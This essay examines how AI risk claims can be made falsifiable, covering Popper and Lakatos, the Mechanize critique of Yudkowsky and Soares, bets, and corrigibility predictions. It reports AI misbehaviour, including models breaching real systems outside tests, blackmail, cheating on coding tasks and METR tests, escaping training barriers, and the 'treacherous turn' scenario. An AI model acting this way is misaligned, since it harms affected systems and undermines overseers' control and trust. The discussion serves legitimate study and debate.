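| Version 4 will kill at least one patient in 2027 | One death | A year without a death |

If one person predicts that an AI agent will cause a patient's death and another denies it, they need to set a date by which the death must happen, so that exactly one of them will turn out to be right. They also have to agree beforehand on who decides whether the agent caused a death, perhaps a coroner, or they will argue about every patient who dies.

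The claims become testable but also narrower, because a hospital with no deaths in 2027 could still have one in 2028. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a death at a hospital would not predict either outcome there, but she could predict deaths at about 10 of 100 similar hospitals. If none of them had a death, her estimate would almost certainly have been wrong.

Claims about what is necessary for safety also need to be falsifiable. An opponent of the agent might say that no AI system is safe unless a human can explain its every step. No record of harmless use could refute this, because he could always say that the harm is still to come. He could make the claim testable by predicting that over the next year, agents nobody can explain will cause at least twice as many serious injuries per 100,000 orders as agents people can explain. Forrest Landry's argument that self-sufficient machines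 would eventually kill everyone has the same weakness, since no period of safety, however long, could refute it.

### Rescue by redefinition

People can also make a claim untestable after the evidence comes in. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must run some risk that observations will contradict it. Herley and van Oorschot report in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that many leading scientists have accepted this idea but many philosophers think it incomplete. People may disagree about whether a particular observation refutes a theory, or whether any could. Popper himself called Darwinism untestable and later withdrew the claim.

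People can save almost any theory from refutation by adding an excuse or changing what its words mean. Popper called this a conventionalist stratagem. In his view, Marx's theory made predictions that failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

The philosopher Antony Flew named this kind of rescue "no true Scotsman". In a common version of his example, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. When he hears that his neighbour does, he answers that no *true* Scotsman would. Herley and van Oorschot note that every Scotsman who goes without sugar still seems to support the man's claim, but nobody can refute it because he has not said who counts as a true Scotsman.

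Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described a similar move in geometry, which he called monster-barring. A cube's corners minus its edges plus its faces gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and mathematicians once thought that every polyhedron, or solid with flat faces, gave 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. In a dialogue Lakatos wrote, a student replies that this object is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. He answers further counterexamples with more definitions.

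The teacher in the dialogue narrows the claim in a better way, by going back to its proof. The proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. This fails for the hollow cube because its inner surface is separate from its outer one. So the teacher limits the claim to solids for which every step of the proof works. People can check this condition without counting corners, so a solid that met it and gave 4 would refute the new claim.

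An excuse invented after the fact can still be a good one. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They could work out from this where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Astronomers later suggested another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity.

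### How to recognise honest narrowing

When people answer a counterexample by narrowing their claim, it helps to ask whether they stated the exception beforehand and whether any observation could still refute the new claim.

| Did they state the exception beforehand? | Does the new claim forbid anything? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The counterexample never contradicted the claim |
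| No | Yes | The old claim was false, and the new one needs its own test |
| Yes | No | They never made a testable claim |
| No | No | They have rescued the claim by redefinition |

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems outside the tests. They attributed some of the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Misconfiguration may well explain how a breach happened, since a model cannot attack a computer it has no way to reach. Whether a developer can also use it to defend a safety claim depends on what that claim was.

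Suppose a developer had said beforehand, "In a properly isolated test, our model cannot affect outside systems." A breach from a badly isolated test would not contradict this claim. But the claim is about the test's isolation and could be just as true of a very dangerous model.

Suppose instead the developer had said, "Our model does only what its task allows." If the task did not allow the attack, the breach refutes this claim no matter how badly the staff had set up the test. Their mistakes may explain how the model was able to get in, but it still did something its task did not allow.

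The developer might then retreat to the narrower claim that its model attacks only computers it believes are part of the exercise. If the testers had wrongly told the model that every computer it could reach was a practice target, this would be a serious defence. The claim would still be false if the model attacked a computer it had recognised as a real target. Investigators could search the model's records for signs of that recognition, and repeat the test with a clear warning about which computers were off limits.

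The words "properly isolated" could still work like "true Scotsman". If the developer says a test wasn't properly isolated whenever a model escapes from it, no model can escape from a properly isolated test by definition. To avoid this, the developer could publish a checklist for proper isolation and have an outsider sign it before each test. If a model escaped after the outsider had confirmed every item, the claim would be false.

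Even a claim that has been narrowed honestly may be of little use to a customer. The hospital's technicians also make mistakes when they set up software, and they probably know less about AI than the developer's staff. If the agent is safe only when it is set up correctly, the board also needs evidence about how often its own technicians get the setup wrong.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

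In November 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a company that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work, accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of making an unfalsifiable prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

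In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask that a theory predicting a murderous superintelligence also make predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it before such a superintelligence exists. They give several reasons for thinking that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory.

- The book's main chapter on why training goes wrong relies on an imaginary conversation between two aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company. It cites almost no experiments.
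- Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover. They rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.
- Yudkowsky and Soares treat this good behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anybody's kindness like this. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.
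- Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave well. Yet they say that their theory was always compatible with both.

The cookie example is weaker than it looks. People trust the colleague partly because they have long experience with human beings and know that very few poison their coworkers. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines. People also discount friendliness from someone who is paid to show it, such as a salesman. So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat a chatbot's good manners as weak evidence, but this isn't evidence of a hidden motive.

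### Human or alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online supplement to their book. For example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They think these examples fit a theory of *human* drives better.

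*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by the commenter S.K., answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it, a drive that nobody has fully explained. S.K. adds that ordinary human drives would not be reassuring anyway, since they did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

People who say a model has "human drives" and people who say it has "alien drives" can claim the same behaviour as evidence because neither side has said what its theory rules out. A model that learned from human writing will usually misbehave in ways that resemble something a person has done, so "human drives" fits almost anything. "Alien drives" fits almost anything too, because any human-looking act could be a performance. The two sides could stop using the words "human" and "alien" and ask how models and people from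 many cultures would choose in 1,000 unfamiliar situations. Each side could write down beforehand how often it expected a model to make a choice that almost no person would make.

### What did the theory predict about language models?

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody on their side expected weak AIs to misbehave much. They often cite the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak and seems more reliable as it gets smarter, then turns on people once it is strong enough to win. It may have been pretending all along, or it may have sincerely tried to make its sponsor happy until it worked out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

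Critics reply that today's models do not seem to be pretending. They also recall that many people once thought it would be hard to get a general AI to do what its users meant. Defenders answer that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. The critics point out that the models follow instructions as well as understand them.

Bostrom published the exception eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so people who cite it now did not invent it to explain away well-behaved chatbots. It is harder to say whether any observation would count against the theory. If weak AIs behave well whether or not strong ones will be deadly, their good behaviour is not evidence either way. But Yudkowsky and Soares also treat *bad* behaviour by weak AIs as evidence for their theory, which is inconsistent with treating good behaviour as no evidence against it.

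Let *H* be the theory and *E* be serious misbehaviour by some model this year. By the rules of probability,

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*).

Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance of serious misbehaviour within a year, which would raise her confidence in the theory to 60%. Then a year without serious misbehaviour has to lower her confidence slightly, to 47.5%, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%. The same reasoning applies to Barnett and colleagues, who cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that developers can make AI safer by fixing problems as they appear. If that progress supports their view, a failure to make such progress would have to count against it.

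### Can an argument be evidence?

One reader objected that Barnett and colleagues had dismissed the book's arguments only because the arguments are not experiments. If there are good reasons to think a behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, its absence from today's systems does not refute those reasons.

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar point through a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with money from new ones. The spokesman tells people to ignore theories and look at the record, because everyone who invested has received 144% of their money two years later. Someone who understands the scheme can predict its collapse from how it works. If new deposits are its only source of money, they must grow by 44% every two years to cover the payments. They would have to reach about 38 times their starting size after 20 years and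 over 50,000 times after 60.

The Ponzi scheme example shows that an argument about how something works can outweigh a perfect record, but not that Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument of this kind. The Ponzi argument depends on the payments coming from new deposits, which an auditor could check today. Experts also agree about how Ponzi schemes end, while AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will be deadly.

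Their argument also has premises that people can examine. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could change only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so developers should get something much closer to what they train for. Another reader replies that developers adjust those connections with a few simple scoring rules, chosen largely by trial and error, so their control is much less precise than that.

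Researchers can study this disagreement in existing models by training a model towards a stated goal, having each side predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations, and then checking the predictions. The results might not apply to a superintelligence, but they would show which side better understood how training works.

### What the prediction of doom forbids

The title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be false if people survived a superintelligence. It is falsifiable if it has a deadline, such as ten years after somebody builds one. But the only experiment that could refute it is building a superintelligence, which the book's authors want to prevent, and if they are right, nobody will survive to record the result. Predictions about earlier events would therefore be useful in practice, though the claim could be true even if it can't be tested.

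"AI will be fine" is no easier to test in advance. A catastrophe would refute it, but too late to help anyone. Until then, both sides may expect much the same. If each thinks there is a 99% chance of no catastrophe next year, a year without one should not change anyone's mind. Someone who concludes that AI will be fine because the prediction of doom is untestable has put the burden of proof on one side without justifying it. Barnett and colleagues could try to justify it by arguing that developers of earlier technologies usually made them safer through trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. They would then be disagreeing about how far past experience applies to superintelligence.

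Some defenders accept part of the criticism. In the discussion of an earlier post, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one conceded that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. The same defender recommended a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the case for danger into six premises and gives each a probability, so a reader who disagrees can say which number is wrong. Together, the probabilities implied about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%.

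Yudkowsky has sometimes made predictions that people could check. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* offers evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If so, people should trust his forecasts less. But people can only fault a prediction for being wrong or too confident if it was possible to test.

### Betting on the end of the world

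Asking two people to bet can show whether they expect different things. In 2026 a reader who thought human extinction this century very unlikely offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of world-changing AI. An ordinary bet would not work, because a pessimist who won would either be dead or have no use for the money because AI had made everyone rich.

The sceptic and a more pessimistic reader therefore discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay the pessimist $1,000 immediately. If the world was still fairly normal at the end of 2034, the pessimist would pay back $2,000, increased in line with the world's stock markets. Leaving that increase aside, the bet favours the pessimist if he thinks an upheaval by then is more than 50% likely. The sceptic thought there was a 25% chance that the pessimist would fail to pay for some ordinary reason, so the bet favours the sceptic if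 he puts the chance of an upheaval below a third (2 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 1). The pessimist liked the structure but postponed his decision.

Even if they had agreed, the bet would have tested how soon AI transforms the world, not whether it kills anyone, because the pessimist would also win if AI made everybody rich. To test the prediction of doom, the two sides need an earlier event on which their predictions differ.

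### Predictions about obedience

Barnett named something like this in an online discussion before the essay appeared. He predicted that over the next few years AI models would become much better at acting on their own but stay about as "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. His opponent expected corrigibility to break down only when AIs became roughly as good as people at pursuing long-term goals, and feared that by then it might be too late to do anything about it. Their predictions differ only if there is a period in which AIs are already this good at pursuing long-term goals but cannot yet overpower people.

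Some events of 2026 bear on this disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, and another OpenAI model bypassed the barriers between it and the internet during training. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view can say that these models pursued goals their developers had not intended. But Barnett and colleagues had already listed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) among the most plausible future risks. They could add that OpenAI noticed the escape, stopped training and demanded stronger evidence before continuing, which is how they expect AI to become safer.

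Whether the escape counts against Barnett's prediction depends on what "corrigible" means. If a corrigible model has to respect the limits people set, the escape counts against him because the model got round a barrier. If it only has to let people switch it off, the escape does not contradict him, since OpenAI was able to stop the training. He could make his next prediction clearer by saying that no leading model will disable or evade a shutdown mechanism before the end of 2028, except in a test designed to tempt it. His opponents could then estimate how likely such an event is, and both sides could name judges to decide whether it has happened.
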